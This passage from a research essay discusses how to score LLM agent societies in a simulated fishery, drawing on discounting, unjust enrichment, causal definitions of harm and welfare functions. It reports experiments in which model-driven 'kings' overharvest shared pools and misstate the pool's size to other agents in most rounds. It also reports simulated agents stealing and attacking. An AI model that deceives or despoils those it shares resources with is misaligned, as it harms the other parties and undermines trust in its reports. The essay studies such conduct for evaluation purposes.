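How discounting treats a resource depends on how fast the resource grows. Suppose $\delta = 0.9$ and a planner wants as much as possible. One fish left in a half-full lake becomes two, worth 1.8 fish today, so the planner leaves it there. But if the society also owns a forest that grows by 5% a round, a tree left standing is worth only $1.05 \times 0.9 = 0.945$ trees today, so the planner fells the whole forest at once. At this discount factor, the rounds after the twelfth carry 28% of the total weight, and those after the fiftieth carry about half a percent.

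The one good argument for discounting is that the later members may never exist. According to *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, weighting each generation by its chance of existing can be fair and consistent if that chance falls fast enough for the expected number of people who ever live to be finite. If an operator has a 2% chance of shutting a society down after each round, $\delta = 0.98$ is reasonable. The argument applies only to risks from outside the society, because if it covered collapses that the agents cause, a society could justify giving its later members less weight by acting recklessly.

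Maximin, a rule that economists take from the philosopher John Rawls, ranks sequences by their worst round. This protects late members as much as early ones, but it can also keep a society poor. From a lake of 80, five agents can take 8 units each forever. If they instead take 7 each in the first round and 8 in the second, the lake fills and they can take 10 each from then on. Maximin ranks this second plan lower because of its first round, even though 7 units are enough to live on.

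The long-run average has the opposite fault, since no finite number of rounds can affect it. Judging a run only by its final stock has a similar fault, because if all five agents starve in round 1, the lake will be full at the end.

The mathematician and economist Graciela Chichilnisky turned these complaints into two axioms. In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), Chichilnisky considers rules $W$ that rank endless sequences of welfare, with each $u_t$ between 0 and 1. Write $(\alpha^K, \gamma_K)$ for the sequence that follows $\alpha$ for $K$ rounds and $\gamma$ after that. A rule is a dictatorship of the present if

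$$W(\alpha) > W(\beta) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists N\;\forall K > N\;\forall \gamma, \sigma:\;\; W(\alpha^K, \gamma_K) > W(\beta^K, \sigma_K).$$

Under a dictatorship of the present, whenever the rule prefers one sequence to another, there is some round after which no change could reverse that preference. Discounting is such a dictatorship for every $\delta$ below 1, because the distant future carries too little weight to reverse any preference. Under a dictatorship of the future, changes to the early rounds never affect the ranking. Chichilnisky's axioms forbid both. They also require the rule to rank all sequences and to count an improvement in any single round as an improvement overall. Maximin fails this last requirement because it ignores gains outside the worst round.

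Rules that meet all these requirements do exist. Under some regularity conditions, they all have the form

$$W(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \lambda_t u_t + \phi(u),$$

where the weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum, and $\phi$ depends only on where the sequence is heading in the long run. In *Sustainable development* (2010), Chichilnisky explains this with a finite list of generations, whose weights decline over time except for some extra weight on the last.

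That version suits a 12-round run. Half of the final stock is what later members could catch in every round, so a designer could score the fishery by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{12} \delta^{\,t-1} H_t + \theta\,\frac{S_{13}}{2}.$$

With $\theta = 0$, the best plan empties the lake in round 12. An extra fish caught in that round adds $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31, to the score when $\delta = 0.9$, and reduces later members' catch by one fish a round. The best plan therefore preserves the lake if $\theta$ is above 0.31.

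*Avoiding Extinction* (Chichilnisky, 2009) connects the choice of $\theta$ to a floor on the long run, which is easier to state. It argues that maximising discounted welfare subject to such a floor is equivalent to maximising a rule that meets both axioms. The weight on the future is then the amount of welfare the society gives up for the last unit of protection. The proof for endless time replaces it with a finite list of periods, which is a doubtful step, but for finite runs this is ordinary constrained optimisation. In the fishery, the floor $S_{13} \ge 70$ corresponds to a weight of 0.31. At that weight the planner is indifferent between keeping the lake and emptying it, whereas the floor rules out emptying it, so a designer who knows the floor should use that.

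Another weakness of the endless version is that a planner can always put off restoring the lake for one more round without lowering the second term, which depends only on where the society ends up. Chichilnisky reports that, for a renewable resource, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. The check on $S_{13}$ avoids the problem because its date is fixed.

### What human indicators teach

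In 2009, a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi advised governments to report sustainability separately from current well-being. A number combining the two, it said, would be like a car meter that added the speed to the remaining fuel. The commission recommended a small set of sustainability indicators that each track changes in some stock. For the economic part, it accepted a monetary measure such as adjusted net saving. For the environment, it asked for physical indicators of how close a society is to dangerous levels of damage, such as the depletion of fishing stocks.

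French figures show why it matters to keep economic and climate indicators separate. Clerc and Gaini, in *Recommendations of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Report*, found that the commission's economic indicator rated the countries they compared as sustainable, though several only by a small margin. The indicator did not reveal that contributions to climate change differed by up to a factor of three between countries.

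Composite indices combine everything into one number anyway. The best known, the UN's Human Development Index, puts health, education and income on a common scale and weights them equally. The United Nations group calls such weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary", since nothing justifies treating one scaled unit of health as worth one of education. The choice of scales also sets an exchange rate between resources. If an index scores the lake out of 100 fish and the batteries out of 40, and weights the scores equally, one battery counts as much as 2.5 fish, though perhaps nobody intended this.

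The UN group settled on a dashboard of 31 indicators, but admits that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when one indicator rises and another falls. It recommended developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, argues that decision-makers who use a dashboard consistently are already ranking its dimensions, so without a published total they have to make up their own. He would publish a total for each major school of thought about justice, with a breakdown of what drives each total.

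This is a strong objection to using dashboards to choose between mixed results. It is weaker against a list of floors, because a society that meets all of them passes without anyone weighing one result against another. But when one society has drained its lake and another has run out of batteries, the list gives no way to tell which did worse.

The Natural Step, a non-profit founded by the Swedish scientist Karl-Henrik Robèrt in 1989, defines sustainability entirely by what must not happen. Future-Fit Business' *Where we need to go* describes The Natural Step's eight conditions as rules of the game, under which anything is possible as long as nobody breaches them. Three forbid systematic increases in nature of substances from the Earth's crust, substances that society produces, and physical degradation. The other five forbid structural obstacles to people's health, influence, competence,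 impartial treatment and sense of meaning. Like the three conditions for agent societies, these eight leave open what a good life contains.

The conditions on nature limit trends rather than levels, which is useful when nobody knows the minimum safe level. In the run with the batteries, a program that flags three consecutive falls would have raised an alarm at the start of round 4, when the agents could still have saved themselves. It would also have flagged a group that was deliberately fishing a full lake down to 80 fish and meant to stop there. And it would have missed a lake that held steady at 40 fish, too few to feed five agents.

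## Writing the condition that no agent gains through another's ruin

Survival and stock conditions produce the same result whether an agent's starvation made a neighbour rich or helped nobody. The third condition is meant to distinguish these cases. Philosophers and lawyers have worked on versions of it for about two thousand years and ran into most of the problems that a programmer meets.

### From Cicero to Gauthier

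In *De Officiis* (44 BC), a book about moral duties, the Roman statesman Cicero argues that profiting by taking from another person is more contrary to nature than death, poverty or pain. He reasons that a society whose members rob each other would break up, just as a body would weaken and die if each part tried to grow strong by drawing off its neighbour's strength. He still allows competition, and borrows an example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who says a runner should strain to win the race but must not trip or push the others. Even a starving wise man may not take food from a useless man, unless the community badly needs the wise man alive.

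The jurist Pomponius turned the idea into a legal maxim in the second century AD. It survives in two versions in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In the first, nobody should grow richer through another's loss. The second adds two words, so that the loss must be through another's loss *and wrong*. The first version would rule out any bargain that turned out badly for one side, while applying the second requires a definition of a wrong.

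Modern courts apply the law of unjust enrichment, which descends from the maxim. Roughly, they ask whether the defendant gained, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, and whether the defendant has a legal ground for keeping it, such as a contract or a gift. Someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake usually has to return it, even though they did nothing to cause it.

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His proviso, adapted from John Locke's limit on private property, forbids people from improving their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. To decide whether A has worsened B's situation, Gauthier compares it with what B could have expected in A's absence. By this test, A worsens B's situation by pushing B into a river, but not by merely walking past while B drowns, so walking past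 does not breach the proviso.

One objection to this baseline comes from the economist James Buchanan, who started instead from what each person could hold by force if there were no agreement. From that starting point, a strong person has no reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier replies with a story about masters who free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service. Once the masters give up force, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise, so bargains that build in past coercion tend not to last. This reply depends on the stronger party actually losing its power to coerce, and an agent that always fishes last and can empty the lake keeps that power.

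Ordinary competition is another problem, since a shopkeeper who opens across the road from a rival does better by making the rival do worse. Gauthier answers that a perfectly competitive market, free of force and fraud, needs no moral constraint, but few real markets are like that.

A further objection arises when five agents without savings share Rehm's lake, whose capacity of 56 units can feed only four. If any one of them were absent, the other four could live, so each agent worsens the others' situation just by eating its 7 fish. A criterion that every agent violates by eating is useless, so a program should compare an agent's act only with alternatives that the agent could have survived.

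### Ruin, and gain against a baseline

Ruin covers both starvation and expulsion, as in the stricter version of the survival condition. Because it requires ruin, this condition is narrower than the principles it derives from. For example, it still holds if A steals 5 fish from B every round and B has 7 left to eat, though Pomponius would object.

A gain is a difference between what an agent got and what it would have got otherwise:

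$$G_A = U_A(\text{actual}) - U_A(\text{baseline}).$$

Suppose agent A takes 60 units from a full lake and the other four take 7 each. They leave 12 units, so the next round starts with 24. The other four have no savings and need 28 in total, so at least one of them starves. If A had taken only 10, its equal share of the sustainable yield, the lake would have filled up again.

Whether A gained depends on the baseline and on how long the program keeps counting.

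| What A could have done instead | A's catch after 1 round | A's catch after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Taken only what it needs | 7 | 84 |
| Taken an equal share of the yield | 10 | 120 |
| Taken the most that keeps the lake full | 22 | 264 |

After one round A has 60 units, more than any of these. After 12 rounds the answer depends on what the other four do with the 24 units that remain. If they split them equally, each gets 6 and starves, and the lake is empty. A then catches nothing more and ends with 60 units, half the 120 that an equal share would have brought.

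But suppose A does the same thing in round 1 and the four follow the usual rule of taking no more than half the stock. They catch 3 each and still starve, while the lake begins to recover. A lives on its savings until the lake is full again in round 6, then takes 50 units a round. It ends with 410 units, 290 more than the equal share.

Counting gains only up to the round when the victims starve removes this dependence on later events. By the end of round 2, A has caught 60 units, compared with 20 under restraint. A also can't satisfy the condition by wasting what it took, which seems right.

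### What the accounts can show

The simplest way to test for "through" is to search the log for cases where one agent starves and another's catch rises soon afterwards. But as we saw earlier, the agent whose catch rises may have done nothing wrong. The test also misses A's 60 units, because A gained them a round before anybody starved.

The accounts are more useful where agents can take things directly from each other. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a band of hunter-gatherers who stay alive by keeping their health points above zero. One agent can rob another, which moves health points from the victim to the robber, so the log can record who robbed whom and how much they took. Agents can also fight, which injures the victim but brings the attacker no health points. If an agent killed a rival and then had the berries to itself, the accounts would show no gain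 from the attack. Even when a robbery is recorded and the victim dies five rounds later, the record doesn't show whether the robbery caused the death, since the victim might have died anyway.

### Replaying the run with one action changed

A counterfactual replay that changes A's action is a better test. Let $Y_j(x)$ be 1 if agent $j$ is ruined when A does $x$, and 0 if not. A's doing $x$ rather than $x'$ ruined $j$ if

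$$Y_j(x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Y_j(x') = 0.$$

Lawyers call this the but-for test, since $j$ would not have been ruined but for A's act. A gained through the ruin only if the same change also explains the gain, so that $U_A(x) > U_A(x')$.

The result can depend on the choice of $x'$. If A takes 10 instead of 60, the other four live. If A takes 50, the lake starts the second round at 44 units. Even if A then lives on its savings, the other four bring the stock down to 32 and then 8, and at least three of them starve in round 4. Taking 50 would have been nearly as bad, but that should not excuse A for taking 60. The criterion therefore has to name the alternative in advance, and an equal share of the yield is the natural choice here.

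A harder problem arises when another agent was ready to cause the same harm. Suppose B has caught nothing and has 7 fish saved. A steals them, and B starves. C had been planning to steal them an hour later. In a replay without A's theft, C takes the fish and B starves anyway, so by the but-for test A did not ruin B.

### Actual causation

Philosophers call the case of the two thieves preemption, and computer scientists have developed definitions of causation that handle it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use one that Joseph Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. An act $X = x$ rather than $x'$ caused an outcome $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$ if three things are true:

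1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. There is some set $W$ of other variables such that changing $X$ to $x'$, while holding $W$ at the values it actually had, produces $\varphi'$.
3. No smaller part of $X$ would do.

The but-for test is the special case in which $W$ is empty. In the theft, let $W$ be C's action. C did not actually steal, so the replay removes A's theft and also keeps C from stealing. B keeps its 7 fish and lives, so A's theft is a cause of B's ruin.

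Choosing which actions to hold fixed is difficult. A 12-round run with five agents contains 60 catches, so changing one leaves 59 others and $2^{59}$ (about $6 \times 10^{17}$) possible sets $W$. Holding all 59 fixed doesn't solve the problem. In the run where A took 60, the other agents starved because there were too few fish to catch. If the replay makes them repeat those poor catches from a full lake, they starve again, and A's actions appear to make no difference. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the causal models used in practice to be small. One workable compromise is to hold fixed only those actions of other agents that respond directly to the act under test, as C's would have.

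Their definition adds a default utility $d$, the level the victim could reasonably expect, because causation alone does not make an act harmful. The act harms the victim if the outcome is worse than $d$ and the act caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, waiters depend on tips, so the default includes one and the customer harms the waiter. The waiter would only miss a benefit in a country where nobody expects a tip.

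Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with a default action instead. The harm of doing $a$ is the expected amount by which the victim would have been better off if the agent had done $\bar a$:

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}.$$

They handle preemption by ignoring the effect of the first thief's act on the second thief, which has the same result as holding C back. They also doubt that any single formula can fit every case. In one example, Alice robs Bob of \$1, which stops Eve from robbing him of \$2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the robbery.

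Beckers and colleagues object that an agent following the default action can never do harm on this account, not even a doctor whose standard prescription sets off a rare allergic reaction. The fishery would have the same problem if the default were always to take 10 fish, because 10 may be too many after a disease has cut the stock. The fishery can use both a default utility, which is the floor of 7, and a default action, which is to take an equal share of the *current* sustainable yield or 7, whichever is larger.

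### When several agents cause a ruin together

Now suppose A, B and C take 28 units each from a full lake, while D and E take 7 each. This time the agents hand everything they don't eat to their owners, so nobody has savings. The total catch is 98, which leaves 2 units. These double to 4, and the lake collapses.

If A alone had taken 10, the next round would have started with 40 units. Even if everyone had taken only 7 from then on, the stock would have fallen to 10 a round later, enough for only one agent, so D or E would have starved. The same is true of B alone and of C alone. By the but-for test, none of the three ruined anybody. But if any two of them had taken 10, the lake would have had 76 units, and all five agents could have continued.

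The definition of actual causation handles this because a cause can combine several acts. The catches of any two of A, B and C are together a cause of the collapse, so each agent is part of a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reach the same conclusion about fishermen who deplete a common stock, but add that a fisherman who expects most of the others to overfish anyway deserves little blame.

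The condition can use the same idea. A run breaks it if there are an agent $j$ and a group $C$ such that

$$Y_j(x_C) = 1, \qquad Y_j(x'_C) = 0, \qquad U_i(x_C) > U_i(x'_C) \;\text{ for some } i \in C,$$

where $x_C$ is what the group did, $x'_C$ is the default for each of its members, and no smaller group would have made the difference. In the example, A and B pass the test as a pair. By the round in which the lake collapses, each has caught 28 units, compared with 20 under restraint.

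Checking every group takes much more computation as the number of agents grows. Five agents form 31 possible groups, and fifteen form 32,767. A program can save work by testing only groups made up of agents that took more than their default, which leaves seven groups here, and by starting with the smallest groups. With a hundred agents, even checking all the single agents and pairs takes 5,050 replays.

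Bank runs show why group tests are worth running. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen depositors, all running on the same language model, decide over twelve rounds whether to keep their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank could survive if they stayed, and nobody told them to harm it, but it still failed in 77% of simulations across seven models. Each withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a discount, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Once many have withdrawn, changing one depositor's choice will seldom save the bank, so testing agents one at a time would often reveal no cause.

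A group verdict says little about how much each member contributed. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake that dies if at least ten of them overfish. All of them do, each believing correctly that his own restraint would change nothing. Tested one at a time, each is almost blameless, though the group clearly is not. Friedenberg and Halpern first measure the group's blame as

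$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is how much the group could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, $c$ is the extra cost of doing so, and $N$ sets how heavily cost counts. They then divide the blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much difference each member makes over all the orders in which the group could form.

Leaving costs aside, A, B and C each get a third of the blame in the example. If A instead takes 40 and B and C take 22 each, the total catch is the same but the shares change. With a default of 10, only pairs that include A could have saved the lake, so A gets two thirds of the blame and B and C get a sixth each. With a default of 7, A could have saved the lake alone, and gets all the blame.

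The cost term matters in the bank runs. The 77% failure rate came from runs in which depositors could not communicate. When Fu and colleagues let them form coalitions whose members committed to stay, the rate fell to 26%. Depositors who ruin a bank when they could easily have coordinated deserve more blame than those who had no way to talk, even if their withdrawals were the same. The condition needs only the causal verdict, but the difference in blame can help a designer decide what to change. Friedenberg and Halpern define blame for a single action per agent, so applying their definition to twelve rounds of fishing goes beyond their theory.

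### Replays with random outputs

All of this assumed that a replay has one result. With language models, $Y_j(x)$ becomes a probability, and the program has to replay each version many times.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for single agents that keeps the actions before a chosen step, lets the model choose again at that step, runs forward repeatedly and reports how the outcomes shift, with confidence intervals. Choosing again at an early step also changes every random choice after it, so a harmless step can appear to matter because a decisive later one came out differently. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial examples with a known cause, but it has not been tested that way on real agents or on a whole society.

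Suppose B starves in 90 of 100 replays in which A takes 60, and in 20 of 100 in which A takes 10. Richens and colleagues use the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that B would have lived if A had taken 10, given that B starved when A took 60. At most 20 of the 90 starvations would have happened even if A had taken 10, so the probability is at least 70 in 90, or 78%. A similar argument gives an upper limit of 89%. A designer could then count a violation whenever the lower limit exceeds 50%.

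Average rates can also hide harm. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but only the second kills people who would have recovered without it, about one patient in ten. Similarly, if B starves in 20% of replays whether or not A acts, A may have no effect on B, or A may ruin B in some runs and save it in others. The probability of necessity could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

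To narrow it down, the program has to reuse the same random choices in both versions, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an environment whose tools failed at random at 24 points and replayed from each, with a fixed rule in place of a model. Replays from 9 of the 24 points departed from the original run when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and replays from 20 points did when it was 20%, because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Once they restored that as well, every replay matched.

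Replays from the same point had always agreed with each other, so comparing only the replays would have hidden the fault. A researcher should therefore first replay the run unchanged and check the result against the original log. An exact match may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, because their outputs can vary even at settings meant to prevent it. Shah notes that a model run on one's own machine with a fixed seed replays exactly.

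Without exact replays, the test needs many runs. Distinguishing a starvation rate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 300 runs of each version. With five agents, testing all 31 groups against the original takes about 9,600 runs.

### Competition, insurance and failure to rescue

Some agents profit from another's ruin, or benefit from not preventing it, without having done anything wrong. A usable condition must not count these cases as violations.

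Competition is the hardest case. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) describes a population of language-model agents that bid for the right to work on the next step of a problem. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and collects any reward that its own step earns. A new agent replaces any agent whose wealth falls below zero. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% as the population changed. The but-for test would count many successful agents as predators, because if they had not bid, some rival might have won, earned the reward and stayed solvent.

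One might separate competition from predation by testing whether the gain depends on the loser's ruin. The program could replay the run with enough added to the loser's account for it to survive. The winner of the auction still earns its reward in the replay, so it did not need the loser's ruin. But A, the agent that took 60 fish, also passes this test, because it would still have had its 60 if somebody had fed the other four. A fails only in the version where it goes on to take 50 units a round from a lake it has to itself.

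The distinction has to come from the default instead, as it does with Chrysippus's runner. In a race or an auction, nobody is entitled to win, so the default is competing within the rules, and the program checks only for violations such as theft or false reports. Where everyone needs the resource to live, the default is a share of it. The condition then resembles Pomponius's second version of the maxim, which refers to a wrong, and the designer has to specify what the wrongs are. Qi and colleagues' agents fall between the two cases, since they compete for the wealth they need to stay in existence. But Qi and colleagues built in that turnover as a way to find better agents, so it makes little sense to require that every agent in such a population survive.

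Insurance is an easier case. Suppose A receives 20 fish from a fund if B starves. A's gain depends entirely on B's ruin, but A passes the test as long as it did nothing to cause that ruin. If A relied on B's help and loses 20 fish when B dies, the payout only replaces the loss, so A gains nothing. A designer may still want to forbid bets on the ruin of strangers because they tempt the bettor to cause it. Britain did so for human lives in 1774, when Parliament required anyone who insured a life to have an interest in it.

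Whether failing to rescue another agent violates the condition depends on the default action. Suppose A has 20 fish saved, B is 2 short of what it needs to survive, and A gives nothing. If A's default is to give 2 fish, then in the replay B lives and A has 2 fewer fish, so both parts of the test are met. If A's default is to keep its own savings, there is no violation. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She has not harmed him unless she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them. In the fishery, the default changes in the same way if B has been contributing fish to a common store that A manages. A society in which nobody helps anybody may still be bad, but it already fails the survival condition when B starves.

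### A king and three peasants

Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives an idea of how the condition would work on real models. Four agents run on the same model and share a pool of up to \$120, which regrows like the lake and collapses if they leave less than \$12. If agent $i$ takes $z_i$ and the group leaves $P$, the agent earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P}{4}.$$

The game has four versions. In the first, the agents have equal powers, and each can take up to \$30 a round. In the second, one of them is a boss, who has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, the boss becomes a king with no limit. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table shows what the four agents earned in total, with the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds in brackets.

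| Model | Equal powers | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,052 (100%) | 1,083 (100%) | 953 (100%) | 640 (60%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 931 (100%) | 938 (100%) | 784 (60%) | 863 (60%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 920 (100%) | 909 (100%) | 916 (100%) | 200 (0%) |
| o3 | 929 (100%) | 704 (40%) | 551 (40%) | 587 (20%) |
| GPT-5 | 925 (100%) | 942 (100%) | 185 (0%) | 178 (0%) |
| Grok-4.1 | 920 (100%) | 345 (40%) | 118 (0%) | 40 (0%) |
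| Llama-3.3-70B | 920 (100%) | 512 (40%) | 62 (0%) | 60 (0%) |
| o4-mini | 611 (40%) | 312 (0%) | 54 (0%) | 49 (0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,032 (100%) | 195 (0%) | 42 (0%) | 46 (0%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 901 (100%) | 904 (100%) | 40 (0%) | 40 (0%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 694 (100%) | 988 (100%) | 40 (0%) | 40 (0%) |

Each entry averages only five runs, but the largest differences are far too big to be chance. The word "king" does not explain them, because when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two of the models, GPT-4o-mini's society still collapsed in every run and GPT-4o's still lasted. The limit on the boss matters a great deal. Across six of the models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

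The agents in this game don't need to eat, so the nearest thing to ruin is the collapse of the pool, which ends everyone's income. GPT-4o-mini's king typically took about \$73 in the first round, which immediately collapsed the pool. Based on the reported averages, the king earned about 25 and each peasant about 6. If the same model's earnings under equal powers had been shared equally, each agent would have received 258. All four agents were ruined, and none of them gained compared with 12 rounds of restraint.

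Grok's king did even more damage in the version with lies. Judging by the scores, the peasants took nothing and the king took all \$120 in the first round. The king earned 40 and the peasants zero, compared with an equal share of 230 under equal powers.

If the program measures gains over all 12 rounds, both societies meet the condition. That is a strange result, because a king who ruined one peasant and kept the pool going for himself would break it, while a king who destroys everything does not. Measuring up to the collapse gives a better answer. Each dollar the king takes adds a third to his payoff but costs every agent a quarter, so he comes out a twelfth ahead and each peasant a quarter behind. By taking \$73 instead of nothing, GPT-4o-mini's king gained about 6 in that round and cost each peasant about 18. On this measure he did gain through the others' ruin, though very little. (A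 king rewarded for his rank instead of his payoff would have done very well.)

Lying mostly affected how the money was divided. Across six of the models, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. When kings could lie, the pool did not collapse significantly sooner, but they took a larger fraction of what the peasants left, and payoffs became less equal.

Borah also compares the models with human kings from an earlier laboratory experiment, but that comparison needs correcting before anyone relies on it. Borah reports that the human kings took \$18.16 on average from a pool in which the peasants had left only \$13.41.

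In the runs where the pool lasted, o3's kings waited until round 12 to take a large share, like the GPT-4o king described earlier. Under this formula, an agent always gains by taking more in the last round. Nobody is ruined within the 12 rounds, so the condition holds. If the society were supposed to continue, failing these runs would require a condition on the stock left at the end.

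## Combining the conditions: welfare functions, priorities and the limits set by social choice theory

A program that checks a run against several conditions produces several results, but comparing two societies usually requires a single result. The program can require a run to meet every condition. It can rank the conditions by priority and compare two runs on a lower condition only when they tie on all the higher ones. Or it can score each condition and add up the weighted scores.

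The same choice arises within a single condition, because the situations of five agents have to be combined into one result. Economists call a rule for doing this a welfare function. To see how much the choice of function matters, suppose three runs of the fishery end with the savings below. The lake then closes for one round, so any agent with fewer than 7 units will starve.

| Rule | Run A: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Run B: 40, 20, 10, 8, 7 | Run C: 100, 12, 8, 3, 2 | Ranking |
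|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 85 | 125 | C, B, A |
| Worst-off agent | 10 | 7 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Product | 100,000 | 448,000 | 57,600 | B, A, C |
| Floor of 7 for everyone | Pass | Pass | Fail | A and B above C |

The sum is the utilitarian rule, the worst-off rule is maximin applied to agents instead of rounds, and economists associate the product with John Nash. The floor rules out C but doesn't rank A against B.

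A second rule can break that tie. If the program first counts the agents at or above 7 and then compares sums, the order is B, A, C. If it compares the worst-off agents instead of sums, the order is A, B, C. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) derives the counting step from axioms. Sufficientarianism is the view that society should bring people up to a "good enough" level and needn't worry about how things are shared above it.

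Another option is to treat floors as constraints and maximise the sum within them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does this for AI systems whose decisions affect many people, with limits on the harm to any person or group. In the example, this selects B, and the floor lowers the total by 40 units compared with C.

A weighted score can imitate a floor by subtracting a penalty for each agent that will starve. Run C has two such agents, so it scores higher than B until the penalty reaches 20 units per agent, and higher than A until it reaches 37.5. A designer who sets the penalty at 15 therefore ranks C above B, accepting two deaths in return for 40 more units, perhaps without noticing.

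Strict priority has the opposite problem. In a society of 100 agents, it would require 99 of them to give up everything above 7 units to lift the last one from 6 to 7. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, argues that giving "enough" such priority is excessive, partly because it ignores how much others lose and how many of them there are. This objection has little force when an agent needs 7 units to survive, but more when somebody chose the floor by judgment, as with the 2 units a round for each owner.

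### A weighted score in use

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a weighted score to search for good rules of conduct. In the simulation, six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B live on a small grid for 40 turns. They form two teams, and each team gathers materials for its own building project. Agents can also send messages, give things away, steal and attack. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least so far.

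Each society has a constitution, which is a list of rules in plain English. The score of a run is

$$\mathcal{S} = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end, and $C$ measures attacks and thefts. Over 30 iterations, a language model kept rewriting constitutions in the light of their scores, and the search carried the better ones forward.

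| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard, protect yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution's top rule is to immediately deposit any material the team needs. Agents given the general principles often announced what they were carrying instead of delivering it. Agents under the evolved rules behaved predictably, so they had little need to talk. Switching from the general principles to the evolved rules roughly tripled productivity.

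But "social actions" includes gifts as well as messages, and the score has no term for either. The search could therefore remove nearly all of them without lowering the score. If relationships are part of flourishing, the society with the highest score almost entirely lacks that part.

The Overseer removes four of the six agents whatever they do, so survival can't exceed 33% and the survival term can't add more than 0.1 to the score. The best possible score is 0.6. The three constitutions without sabotage all got the full 0.1 for survival, so their ranking depends entirely on productivity and conflict.

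The weights also allow a large amount of violence. A society that finished both projects with two survivors and the maximum level of conflict would score

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4,$$

which is higher than the peaceful society with general principles. Conflict reaches its maximum at ten hostile acts, so the eleventh attack costs nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights and found that the evolved constitution always scored higher than the general principles, which always scored higher than sabotage. No positive weights could have changed that order, because in the table the evolved constitution does at least as well as the general principles on all three measures, and the general principles do better than sabotage on all three. The result therefore supports the chosen weights less than it seems to. The weights do matter for the constitution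 that Claude wrote, which had more productivity and more conflict than the general principles. It would rank below them if conflict weighed more than about 2.3 times as much as productivity.

The experiment also defines success separately, requiring both finished projects and at least one living member of each team. A successful run without conflict scores exactly 0.6. The paper reports that individual runs under the evolved rules scored between 0.550 and 0.570, so on those figures none succeeded. Rules can therefore score close to the maximum even when no run succeeds.

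*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also uses a weighted score for the fishery. It gives a weight of 2/8 each to survival time, survival rate and the absence of over-usage, and 1/8 each to total catch and equality. Suppose we apply this score to the version in which agents must eat. If one agent takes 50 units every round and the other four starve, the lake lasts, no single catch counts as over-usage, and the run scores about 0.90. If all five agents take 7 units each instead, the run scores about 0.96. The weights suit the paper's purpose, which was to measure sustainability in a game without starvation, but here they would lower the score by only 0.06 when four agents die.

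### Two ways a score can go wrong

Inequality indices such as the Gini coefficient can rank a society lower when everyone in it is better off, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfarist Control Design*. If the agents in run A had 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 units instead of 10 each, all five would gain, but the Gini coefficient would get worse. Equality can be one term in a score, but a designer should not maximise it by itself.

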